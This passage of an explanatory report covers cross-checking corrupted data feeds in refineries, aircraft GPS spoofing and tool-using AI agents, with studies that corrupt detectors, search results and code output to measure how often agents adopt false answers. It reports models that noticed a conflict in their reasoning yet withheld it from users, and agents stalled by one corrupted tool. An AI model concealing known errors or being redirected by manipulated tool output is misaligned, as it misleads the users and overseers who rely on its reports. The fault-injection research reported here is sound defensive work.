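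The flow readings told a different story. At 10:10am the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Liquid that enters and doesn't leave must accumulate, so

rise in feet per hour = (inflow − outflow) ÷ (24 × barrels per foot of tower)

The tower held about 3,700 barrels when full, or roughly 22 per foot. The displayed flows should therefore have raised the level by about 30 feet an hour. The table starts from the transmitter's reading of 8.85 feet when the startup resumed at 9:51am, and assumes the flows stayed constant.

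| Time | Level on the transmitter | Level calculated from the displayed flows | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16am | 8.65 feet | 51 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50am | 8.4 feet | 68 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42pm | 8 feet | 94 feet | 140 feet |

The calculated levels are too low, partly because the outflow reading was also wrong. The CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving the tower. The tower also started with more liquid than the transmitter could show, and the liquid expanded as it warmed. Even a rough calculation could still distinguish 8 feet from 94. A check can be much less precise than the feed it tests, as long as its error is small compared with the disagreement.

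Nobody calculated the difference between inflow and outflow. The control system showed the two on separate screens without computing the difference, and the startup procedure did not tell operators to work it out. After a similar accident at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994, Britain's safety regulator had recommended that such displays include a summary of the balance where appropriate.

A balance of flows tracks the amount of liquid, but not exactly its height. Just before 1pm, liquid began to leave the tower, and by 1:04pm more was leaving than entering. But the heated liquid kept expanding, and at 1:14pm it spilled out of the top. The vapour exploded six minutes later. A controller that looked only at the flows might have concluded after 1:04pm that the danger was passing.

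### Checking a satellite position against inertial navigation

Aircraft crews face a similar problem when someone interferes with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a false position or time. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns that spoofing is harder for crews to notice than jamming, and that crews have no specific alert to distinguish the two.

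*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, reports 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, about double the 2021 rate. The 2025 figure is provisional and counts only lost signals, so it misses spoofing that a receiver accepts as genuine. EASA recorded about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to an Aviation Week article excerpted in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The same article gives an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.

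Receivers can compare the signals from different satellites and raise an alert if they are inconsistent. This check amounts to a vote among the satellites, so a spoofer who imitates all of them consistently may pass it. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes the company APG, which warns that sophisticated attacks can sometimes evade the check and advises combining satellite navigation with other sources.

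An inertial navigation system can check GPS because it uses no radio signal, so a spoofer cannot directly alter its readings. It measures the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and adds them up from a known starting point, but small errors build up. A system that drifts by up to 2 nautical miles an hour could be wrong by 6 miles after three hours. It would still expose the sudden GPS jumps of 50 to several hundred miles that a pilot describes in Business Aviation Insider (2025), but it could not confirm that a 4-mile shift was false.

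This check is weaker on the many aircraft that use GPS to correct the inertial system's drift. According to techntrek (2026), a blog that summarises an FAA guide, the inertial system can absorb a false GPS position and keep reporting it until someone realigns the system, even after the real signals return. The two positions then agree because the false GPS position has corrupted the inertial one. EASA (2026) lists errors in these hybrid positions among the symptoms of spoofing. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) advises crews to prepare by switching off the hybrid mode, where the aircraft has one, and disconnecting GPS from the flight management system, but says the manufacturer's and airline's procedures come first.

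It is also hard to tell when spoofing has ended. Niknejad (2026), in *ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI*, warns that a receiver may seem to have recovered while false data remain in its memory, and that position errors can return hours later. Only a complete restart guarantees recovery, so normal-looking GPS output is a poor reason to start trusting the receiver again.

EASA wants crews to monitor their position with ground-based radio beacons and compare satellite time with another clock. It also wants airlines to check, before a flight into an affected area, that any system replacing a broken one does not rely on satellites. IATA recommends confirming the aircraft's location with air traffic control before trying to diagnose the fault.

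Air traffic control can provide an independent position only if the controller has radar or another way to locate the aircraft that doesn't rely on its GPS. Aircraft broadcast their own GPS positions, and spoofing corrupts those broadcasts. A controller who relied on them would unknowingly repeat the false position to the crew, as happened with the altitude on Lion Air 610.

### Four intrusion detectors and a check on raw data

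Yuchen Zhang's October 2026 study, *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, measures how much an independent channel helps a language-model agent, and how much harm the channel does when it is unreliable. The agent classifies network flows, which are records of traffic between computers, as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. It can also abstain and pass a flow to a human analyst.

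The agent receives only a label and a confidence score from each of four detectors, not the traffic itself. Three of the detectors are right at least 99% of the time. The fourth is right 81% of the time and can only distinguish normal traffic from abnormal. Zhang corrupted up to three detectors at once so that they gave the same wrong answer, labeling attacks as harmless or harmless traffic as an attack. In the main experiment, the wrong answers had the confidence scores that the detectors normally give when they are right, so the scores did not reveal the corruption.

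Zhang tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one corrupted detector, the accuracy of these two fell to between 50% and 72%, counting abstentions as errors. They seldom accepted the false answer. Instead they abstained, more often as the corrupted detector's confidence rose. Qwen-7B abstained on 1% of flows when that confidence was 0.5 and on 13% when it was 0.99. The 14-billion-parameter model abstained even more. Anyone who controlled one detector could therefore stall these agents without having to make them accept a false answer.

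Llama also abstained on 63% of 300 flows where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, although simple statistical rules got at least 99% of these flows right. The models' explanations suggest that they mostly counted tools. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of their explanations cited the conflict, even when three detectors agreed against one.

#### How the check works

Zhang's check uses 82 measurements of the flow itself, which corrupted detectors cannot change. It compares them with up to 20,000 known examples of each category and calculates a trust score for each possible answer:

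trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other category ÷ distance to the nearest example of this category

A score above 1 means that the flow most resembles examples of that category. If the nearest port scan is 2 units away and the nearest example of anything else is 6 units away, "port scan" scores 3. The method then works as follows:

1. Count the detectors' votes equally and ignore their confidence scores.
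2. Accept the winning answer if at least three of the four detectors support it and the trust score does too.
3. Otherwise, use the trust score to test the leading answers.

Zhang tried two ways of carrying out the last step. The first is a fixed rule that chooses whichever of the two leading answers has the higher trust score, or abstains if that score is not above 1. In the second, a language model decides based on the detectors' outputs and the trust scores. The table gives the accuracy of each method, with a range where the result depended on whether the same detectors stayed corrupted or changed from flow to flow.

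| Method | No corrupted detectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, unaided | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama-8B, unaided | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Raw-data check added as a fifth vote | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Fixed rule with the check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Qwen-7B with the check | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Llama-8B with the check | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |

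The fifth vote uses the same raw data as the other methods with a check, but three corrupted detectors can still outvote it. Testing the leading answers against that data avoids this problem.

#### Why a fixed rule often did better

The fixed rule did as well as the language models when no more than one detector was corrupted, and better when two were. It only compared the scores, while the models sometimes abstained or misread them. In 100 cases, 94 of them involving Llama, a model with the check still adopted the corrupted answer. The trust score favoured the right answer in all 100, yet 91% of the explanations cited the check, typically as support for the wrong answer. A later prompt that stated the result in words reduced these mistakes, but Zhang wrote it after seeing failures on the test data and treats its success as a hypothesis.

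The models were more accurate than the rule only when three detectors were corrupted, and Llama's advantage was small enough to be chance. The rule's errors there were all abstentions, whereas Llama adopted the false answer in 6% to 8% of cases. If missing an attack is much worse than asking an analyst to look, the rule is the safer choice even then. It is also cheaper and easier to audit.

#### Why reliability weights backfired

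An earlier version of the method gave more weight to detectors that seemed reliable. It used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate reliability from agreement among detectors, then weighted each detector by log-odds. When the same two detectors stayed corrupted, their agreement made them look almost perfectly reliable. The weights then left the uncorrupted detectors with no effective influence before the check could help.

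With these weights, the method sent only 58% of flows for checking, and the right answer was among the two candidates for 60% of flows. With equal weights, it sent every flow for checking, and the right answer was among the candidates for 99.5%. Removing the weights also raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77% to 100%. An agent should keep minority answers available until it has tested them, because a check can't select an answer that an earlier step discarded.

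Extra information could also do harm. In a pilot with three corrupted detectors, Zhang showed the model a combined probability calculated from the detectors' outputs, and the model followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow. The probability looked like new evidence but only repeated the corrupted detectors' reports.

#### When the check itself was wrong

In the main experiment the raw-data check was right every time, so an agent that ignored all four detectors and used only the check would have had a perfect score. Those results don't show how to weigh the check against the detectors when both can be wrong. Zhang therefore mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which cut the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%.

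With at most one corrupted detector, the method was only about as accurate as the check, and it could fail even when all four detectors were right. When the check was wrong, the fixed rule usually abstained, while Qwen nearly always adopted the mistake. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked much better here, with at least 98% accuracy, because the detectors could outvote it.

With two or more corrupted detectors, the order reversed, and the noisy check did better than the fifth vote. With three, the language models with the noisy check were right 52% to 81% of the time, compared with 7% to 27% for the fifth vote. The better method therefore depends on how many feeds are likely to be corrupted at once, which an agent usually doesn't know.

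#### How far the results carry

The corruption was synthetic and did not adapt to the defence. The traffic came from a 2017 laboratory dataset that Zhang divided at random, so the test flows closely resembled the known examples. This probably made both the detectors and the check look better than they would on a live network. The study also left out three rare kinds of attack and did not test unfamiliar ones, for which the check would have no examples. The models were small, compressed versions from 2024, and larger models may weight the evidence differently.

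The check was also independent only of the detectors. An attacker who disguised the traffic itself would change the measurements that both the check and most of the detectors use.

### When cross-checking is the wrong default

Cross-checking is useful only if the agent can get the result and act on it before harm occurs. If gauge C is right, the tank will overflow in five minutes. An operator needs ten minutes to measure the level by hand, so the controller should close the valve first and check afterwards. Franklin (2026) points out in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that a crew's workload rises quickly as it compares several navigation sources, and on approach there may be little time to spare.

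False terrain warnings show how much the time available for cross-checking can vary. A spoofed position can trigger an aircraft's "pull up" warning, and EASA reports that some crews have responded with steep climbs they had not coordinated with air traffic control. Near the ground, a crew can't safely spend a minute working out whether the warning is real. At 35,000 feet, which is higher than any mountain, the crew can glance at the barometric altimeter and see reason to doubt it.

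Cross-checking is also a poor default when the agent has no channel independent of the feeds. Even a promising check can have a weakness, as in these examples.

| Disputed feed | Possible check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Inflow minus outflow | The tank leaks or a flow meter is wrong |
| Satellite position | Inertial navigation | False GPS data have corrected the inertial system |
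| Detector's label | Raw network traffic | An attacker has disguised the traffic |
| Sub-agent's summary | The original document | The document itself is false |
| Token price on one exchange | The issuer's redemption price | The issuer stops redeeming the token |

If the agent looks for independent evidence and finds none, it should remain as uncertain as before. MNGO's main markets all supplied Mango's oracle, so an agent looking for another price would probably have found either the same distorted markets or very little trading.

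A check that is less accurate than the feeds can make decisions worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the feeds' combined answer is right 99% of the time, and an independent check is right 90% of the time. The feeds are right and the check is wrong in 0.99 × 0.10, or 9.9%, of cases. The reverse happens in only 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%. Therefore, when the two conflict, the feeds are right 11 times out of 12, and an agent that always followed the check would lower its accuracy from 99% to 90%.

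Manipulation can reverse this. If it lowers the feeds' accuracy to 70%, the check is right in nearly four out of five conflicts. The agent therefore needs to estimate how likely manipulation is, as well as how accurate its feeds and its check normally are.

Designers can measure a check's normal accuracy by running it routinely, including when the feeds agree. At Texas City, the outflow meter showed more than 4,000 barrels a day with the valve shut. Comparing the reading with the valve's position would have revealed the error and shown that it was too small to explain away an inflow of 20,000 barrels a day.

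## Choosing the default in advance

An agent may have only seconds to respond when its feeds disagree, so its designers should choose a default response before it goes into service. They can compare the options by expected loss, which they calculate for each response by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The response with the lowest total has the smallest loss on average.

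### Costs for the tank

In the tank example, gauges A and B read about 70% and gauge C reads 95%. Let *p* be the probability that C is right. Suppose an overflow costs 1,000, closing the valve costs 10 in lost production, and a check costs 1. The numbers are made up, and only their ratios matter. The check gives the right answer 95% of the time, whichever gauge is right, and it finishes before the tank can overflow.

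If the controller keeps filling, the tank overflows only if C is right, so the expected cost is 1,000*p*. Closing the valve costs 10 in either case. If the controller checks first and acts on the result, the expected cost has three parts:

- The check itself always costs 1.
- Closing the valve adds 10 × (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)), because the check points to C in 95% of the cases where C is right and 5% of those where C is wrong.
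- Overflows add 1,000 × 0.05*p*, because the check wrongly clears the tank in 5% of the cases where C is right.

The total is 1.5 + 59*p*. The controller could also fill the tank slowly. If the delay costs 3 and gives staff time to prevent four out of five overflows, the expected cost is 3 + 200*p*.

| Chance that C is right | Keep filling | Fill slowly | Check, then act | Close the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
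| 0.1% | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 13 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 43 | 13.3 | 10 |

Checking has the lowest average cost when *p* is between about 0.2% and 14%. Below that range, the check costs more than the risk it removes. Above it, the controller should close the valve at once, because the risk of an overflow that the check fails to prevent is too high. At 20%, such overflows alone cost 10 on average, as much as closing the valve.

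When the check is available, filling slowly never has the lowest expected cost. Without the check, it does when *p* is between about 0.4% and 3.5%, and closing the valve does above that. These thresholds are far below 50%. A controller that simply acted on the more likely reading would keep filling when *p* was 40%, at an expected cost of 400.

A designer can estimate *p* from failure rates. Suppose gauge C reads far too high on 1 fill in 1,000, and the pipe that A and B share gets blocked on 1 fill in 10,000. When the feeds conflict, the odds are 10 to 1 that C is wrong, so *p* is about 9% and the controller should check. If A and B were on separate pipes and each failed independently on 1 fill in 1,000, both would fail on only 1 fill in a million. Then *p* would be at most about 0.1%, and the controller should keep filling. The right response to the same three readings therefore depends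 on how many independent feeds there are.

### When halting is expensive

If closing the valve stops a production line and costs 200 instead of 10, checking and then acting on the result costs 11 + 230*p*, because every false alarm from the check is now expensive. Filling slowly still costs 3 + 200*p*, which is less at every value of *p*, and it is now the cheapest of the four responses when *p* is between about 0.4% and 98.5%. If slow filling isn't possible, checking is cheapest between about 1.4% and 82%.

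Designers can also combine responses by having the controller check first, then fill slowly only if the check points to C. This costs about 1.2 + 243*p*, which beats filling slowly from the start as long as *p* is below about 4%.

A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. If halting did as much harm as an overflow, the controller would have no reason to close the valve, whatever the result of the check.

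### When nobody knows the probability

A designer who is uncertain about *p* can still use the expected-cost method, because each formula above is a straight line in *p* and so only the average value of *p* matters. If the designer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 41%, the controller can use 21%. Checking then has an expected cost of 13.9 and halting has an expected cost of 10, so the controller should close the valve.

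Sometimes there is no good basis for an average, for example when the type of sensor is new or someone may be manipulating the data. The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call minimax, doesn't need one. It assumes the worst value of *p* for each response, then picks the response with the smallest loss. With the original numbers, the worst case is always that C is right. The loss is then 1,000 for continuing, 203 for filling slowly, 60.5 for checking and 10 for halting, so the controller halts.

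The rule's weakness is that it doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is. An agent following it would still close the valve if the chance that C was right were one in a million, and it would halt at every false alarm.

A variant of the worst-case rule picks the response with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost of a response over the best one in hindsight. Suppose halting costs 200 and the controller can only continue, check or halt. Under the plain worst-case rule it halts, because checking could cost 241. But if C turns out to be wrong, the regret is 200 from halting and only 11 from checking. If C turns out to be right, checking costs 41 more than halting. The largest possible regret is therefore 41 from checking, 200 from halting and 800 from continuing, so under the regret rule the controller checks.

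Engineers can often set an upper limit on *p* even when they can't estimate it. With the original costs, if they are confident that *p* is at most 10%, the worst-case cost is 7.4 for checking and 10 for halting, so the controller should check. If *p* could be as high as 30%, checking could cost 19.2, so the controller should halt. Worst-case reasoning also makes more sense against a manipulator than against wear or accidents, because a manipulator can look for situations where the agent's default does the most damage.

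### Four questions for the designer

The invented costs stand in for facts that a designer has to find out.

The loss from halting depends on whether the system has a safe state. Closing the valve caused a loss of only 10 because a tank with its valve shut stays harmless. In other systems the loss grows as the halt goes on, as it did when Waymo's cars blocked streets. If a halt causes a loss of 10 an hour and an operator takes 20 hours to arrive, the loss to use when choosing the default is 200.

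**Can anyone undo the action?** If the liquid could flow back into the tank, an overflow might cost 20 instead of 1,000. The controller should then keep filling without a check if *p* is below 15%. Designers can sometimes lower this cost by making actions reversible. For example, a language-model agent could move files to a folder where the user can restore them instead of deleting them.

**How much time is there?** The figures are based on a quick check, such as calculating the level from the inflow. Measuring the level by hand would take too long to prevent an overflow, so it could only shorten a halt.

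If someone could profit from either response, failure records are a poor guide to *p*, and the damage from a single halt is a poor guide to the total. Forcing the valve shut 100 times does as much damage as one overflow.

The answers can differ between two decisions by the same agent, so one default for the whole agent may be too crude.

| Decision | Is it safe to wait? | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Who could profit from bad data? | Reasonable default |
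|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a tank with acid | Yes | No | Someone who wants production to stop | Close the valve, then check |
| Making a new loan against a token | Yes | Rarely | A borrower who inflates the price | Refuse until the feeds agree |
| Flying an aircraft in cruise | No | Not always | Usually nobody | Hold steady and alert the crew |
| Deleting a user's files | Yes | Only with a backup | Whoever supplied the false data | Ask the user |
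| Summarising news reports | Yes | Yes, with a correction | Whoever published a false report | Finish, and describe the conflict |

Liquidating a loan doesn't fit the table, because neither acting nor waiting is reliably the cautious choice.

### What published rules ask for

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to settle the default in advance by defining a safe state for each safety function. If a safety system develops a dangerous fault, the operators must keep the plant safe by other means or bring it to that state.

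*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the systems that run plants, dams and other infrastructure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries. They want operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, so that an AI failure doesn't disrupt critical operations. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

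Going back to older controls doesn't necessarily settle a disagreement between feeds. A conventional controller that reads the same three gauges has to resolve the same conflict, and an operator may have lost the skills to take over. In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners warn about this loss of skills and recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. They also caution that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

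Companies that develop general-purpose language models have to write rules for a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has elements of all three responses:

- On stopping, it tells the model to default to inaction if two of its highest-level rules conflict.
- On asking, it tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.
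- On proceeding, it calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Elsewhere, OpenAI explains that it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while controlling the side effects.

The 2025 text also gives tool outputs no authority, so a model should normally ignore an instruction in a search result. This helps against planted commands but not against false figures. The rule about inaction covers conflicts between OpenAI's own principles, not between data sources.

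OpenAI has since revised the document, including a major update on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more emphasis on good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, within the limits of human intent and oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section states that models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases with conflicting evidence are often difficult.

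Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, also relies mainly on judgement. Anthropic accepts that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour. Elsewhere, it wants the model to apply broad principles, because people can apply rules badly in unforeseen situations. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these documents.

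Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 favours stopping more strongly. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

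These approaches could lead to different behaviour on the same job. Suppose an agent has to delete expired customer records, and two databases disagree about which ones have expired. The 2025 *Model Spec* suggests asking first, because deletion is hard to reverse. Anthropic's approach leaves more of the decision to the model. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should leave the job unfinished rather than bypass a rule, such as an approval requirement. CISA's guidance is about industrial equipment, but the equivalent here would be to hand the job to a person or an older program. A company that uses such an agent should therefore write its own rule for conflicting records, including whom the agent should ask.

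### Agents that learn when to ask

Designers can't foresee every disagreement, so some researchers study agents that learn when to ask for help. Ordinary trial and error is unsuitable because the tank controller would have to cause overflows to learn how to avoid them.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for agents that can get stuck in states they cannot leave on their own, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. The agent learns to recognise and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one. On a set of control tasks, the method needed less experience and fewer human interventions than earlier methods. But asking afterwards works only if the helper can repair the damage, for example by putting the object back on the table. It is too late to call an operator after an acid spill.

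*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) deals with irreparable harm. Its agent can ask a mentor what to do a limited number of times. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. It can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn.

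Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. They use a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They allow infinitely many possible states. Their method keeps two totals growing more slowly than the number of decisions:

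1. The reward that the agent loses compared with the mentor, which they call regret.
2. The number of questions it asks.

If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%). The limit on regret also makes early disasters unlikely, because the agent would lose reward at every step after one.

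The proof depends on assumptions that can fail when feeds conflict. A mentor must be available, and the agent is only as safe as the mentor's decisions. An operator reading the same blocked gauges as the controller may give the wrong answer. The agent must also be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. If closing the valve is right at 94%, for example, it is probably right at 95% too.

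A more serious problem is that the agent has to know which state it is in. When A and B disagree with C, the conflict can look unfamiliar and prompt a question. But if all three gauges were stuck at 70%, a nearly full tank would look like an ordinary one, and the agent would see no reason to ask. Plaut and colleagues show that asking can replace dangerous experiments, but an agent still needs a separate way to detect bad feeds. Their guarantee also applies to the long run, so the agent could still ask many questions or make many mistakes in its first week.

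### Are fixed defaults too predictable?

A manipulator who knows an agent's default can plan around it. If the agent checks only large disagreements, the manipulator can keep each change small, as the trader at Harvest Finance did by staying within the 3% limit. This is a reason to avoid relying on a single threshold, but not a good reason to leave the response undefined. Anyone who can use an agent repeatedly can learn how it responds, even if its designers never wrote that down, and a smart contract's code is usually public.

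A fixed default is useful because people can audit it. A tester can feed the controller thousands of combinations of readings and confirm that it closes the valve whenever it should. After an accident, investigators can find out whether the agent broke its rule or the rule was wrong. When an agent decides each case by judgement, investigators may have only its explanation, which may be inaccurate.

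Random checks can make a default harder to exploit without making it harder to audit. Suppose the agent checks, at random, one in ten of the disagreements it would normally ignore, and each check detects manipulation 95% of the time. A manipulator has a 9.5% chance of being caught on a single try, and about an 86% chance of being caught at least once in 20 tries. An auditor can't predict which cases the agent will check, but can confirm that it checks about a tenth of them.

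Fixed rules can also fail in situations that nobody anticipated, as Anthropic warns. Cruise's software was following a rule when it pulled over after a supposed side impact. But engineers could trace the outcome to that rule, and the company could change it for every car.

Designers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting the agent's judgement make the default stricter but never looser. The tank controller could close the valve if something looked wrong, even when no rule required it, but it could not keep filling when a rule required it to stop. This arrangement works when one direction is clearly safer and needless halts do little harm. For liquidations, where neither direction is always safer, designers would have to limit the agent's judgement in both directions.

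## Testing how AI agents respond to bad feeds

Researchers test how language-model agents respond to bad feeds by using fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a feed and counting how often the agent goes wrong. A tester can check a tank controller by comparing its responses with the rule it follows, but this doesn't work for most language-model agents, because their responses depend on the task, the wording and, in part, chance.

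### Changing only what the tool returns

A useful experiment keeps the task, prompt and settings fixed and varies only what the agent gets from its tool. It needs one run where the tool gives a false reply, one where it gives a correct reply, and one with no tool. Without the correct-reply run, an agent that ignored its tools would look perfect, since no false reply could mislead it. The run with no tool shows what the agent can do alone.

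Poor scoring can hide the effect of a bad feed. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one detail of an agent's first tool call after the model had written it. For example, a request for London's weather became a request for Manchester's, so the tool gave an accurate answer to the wrong question. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, as measured by a program that compared each answer with the data the right call would have returned. When a panel of three language models scored the same runs, the measured rise was only 2.5 percentage points. The panel had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and marked most answers wrong with or without the change.

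Gemini-2.0-Flash, one of the seven models, looked immune to altered data because its error rate was about 95% with or without it. The rate was that high because the model executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often made up the results. The test software was partly responsible for the lack of tool use, since it ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same message also requested a tool.

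The order of events matters too. If an agent reads a false price, buys something and only then finds the true price, the log contains both prices, but the agent did not ignore the true one. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore requires testers to reconstruct when contrary evidence reached the agent and when the agent used the false data. Accounting for this order materially changed the results in 1,191 runs with injected faults, on five agent configurations.

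### False results from search, sub-agents and code

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, on 14 models and three tools.

- For web search, they used 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to give the same wrong answer, usually one that had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one. A search for Germany's chancellor might return the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.
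- For the sub-agent, they replaced one main claim in a summary of a paper or novel. One false summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- For the code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems. They multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

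The table gives averages across the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

An agent that can't answer a question on its own has good reason to rely on a search, so the researchers also report an override rate. This is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but did not orbit, after the search returned false results.

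Even an override can be the result of a sensible policy, if search is normally more accurate than the agent's memory.

That defence is weaker for arithmetic, where some errors were obvious. Agents adopted 14.7% of the results with the wrong sign and 56.3% of those with the right sign. In a separate condition, where the researchers used factors from about 2 to 101, agents adopted 24.5% of the results. In search, they adopted 12.6% of answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

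Agents seem to trust a number more when it comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. Across six of the models, agents adopted false arithmetic 40.2% of the time when the code executor returned the number and 1.8% of the time when the user's message stated it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had told agents with the executor to use it, while the others had no tool.

Longer tasks did not reliably make agents more careful. When agents were given a sub-agent's false report to answer questions about a long document, the adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%. On tasks that combined a factual lookup with a calculation, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools gave false results.

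### Agents that notice a conflict and don't mention it

Across search and code, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content. One model, Muse Glimmer-30B, wrote two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

Some of the other models had apparently noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the code runs where these models adopted a false number, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time, and the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. One model never warned the user, and the other did so in 7% of cases. The conflict figures include remarks about rounding and formatting, so they overstate how often the models recognised a serious error. The figures for the correct value are stronger evidence that the models noticed the problem.

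Most models also made more tool calls when the code executor gave false results. A monitoring program could use such signs, for example by holding back an answer if the reasoning mentions a conflict and the answer doesn't. That check requires access to the reasoning, and for the GPT and Gemini models the researchers could get at most summaries, and often nothing.

### Prompts, labels and training

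Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models. The first told the agent to compare a tool's result with what it already knew. The second told it to verify a conflicting result with a different follow-up call, and the third told it to disclose conflicts to the user.

| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
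| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

The researchers recommend the verification prompt as a starting point, because it reduced adoption with all three tools and hardly affected accuracy when the tools were right. The comparison prompt did better on search and sub-agents but made agents doubt correct results too. In search, nearly all of the resulting drop in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 91% to 72%.

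The experiment probably understates how much verification can help. The researchers also rewrote the results of follow-up searches, so an agent that searched again usually found the same false answer and had no independent source to check against. An agent running code could have detected the fault by computing a sum with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, because the executor multiplied every number it printed by the same factor.

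Reliability labels had a small effect. Marking every search result "Low" reliability, and telling the agent to consider the label, cut adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%. Marking them "High" gave 74.9%. Without the instruction to consider them, labels made no clear difference.

Training was no more successful. The researchers tried several standard methods on three open models:

- Training on examples of successful runs lowered accuracy with correct results on all three, by up to 11 percentage points. One model also adopted more false answers than before.
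- Training on pairs of responses, in which the preferred one resisted the false result, cut adoption by one to five points.
- Rewarding correct answers lowered adoption slightly on one model and raised it slightly on the other two.

Each method used only a few hundred examples or questions, so larger efforts might do better. Some evidence also suggests that the models have information they don't use. A simple classifier could tell correct code results from false ones almost perfectly by reading the models' internal activity, even in runs where the model had accepted the result. But adjusting that activity directly was a crude remedy, since at the strongest setting one model's accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

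### When no evidence is better than bad evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tests whether an agent with a misleading search tool would do better with no evidence at all. The agents answered questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. They had the same prompt and available actions in every condition, but their searches returned correct pages, irrelevant pages or no evidence. The study scored answers using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

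| Model | Correct pages | No evidence | Misleading pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

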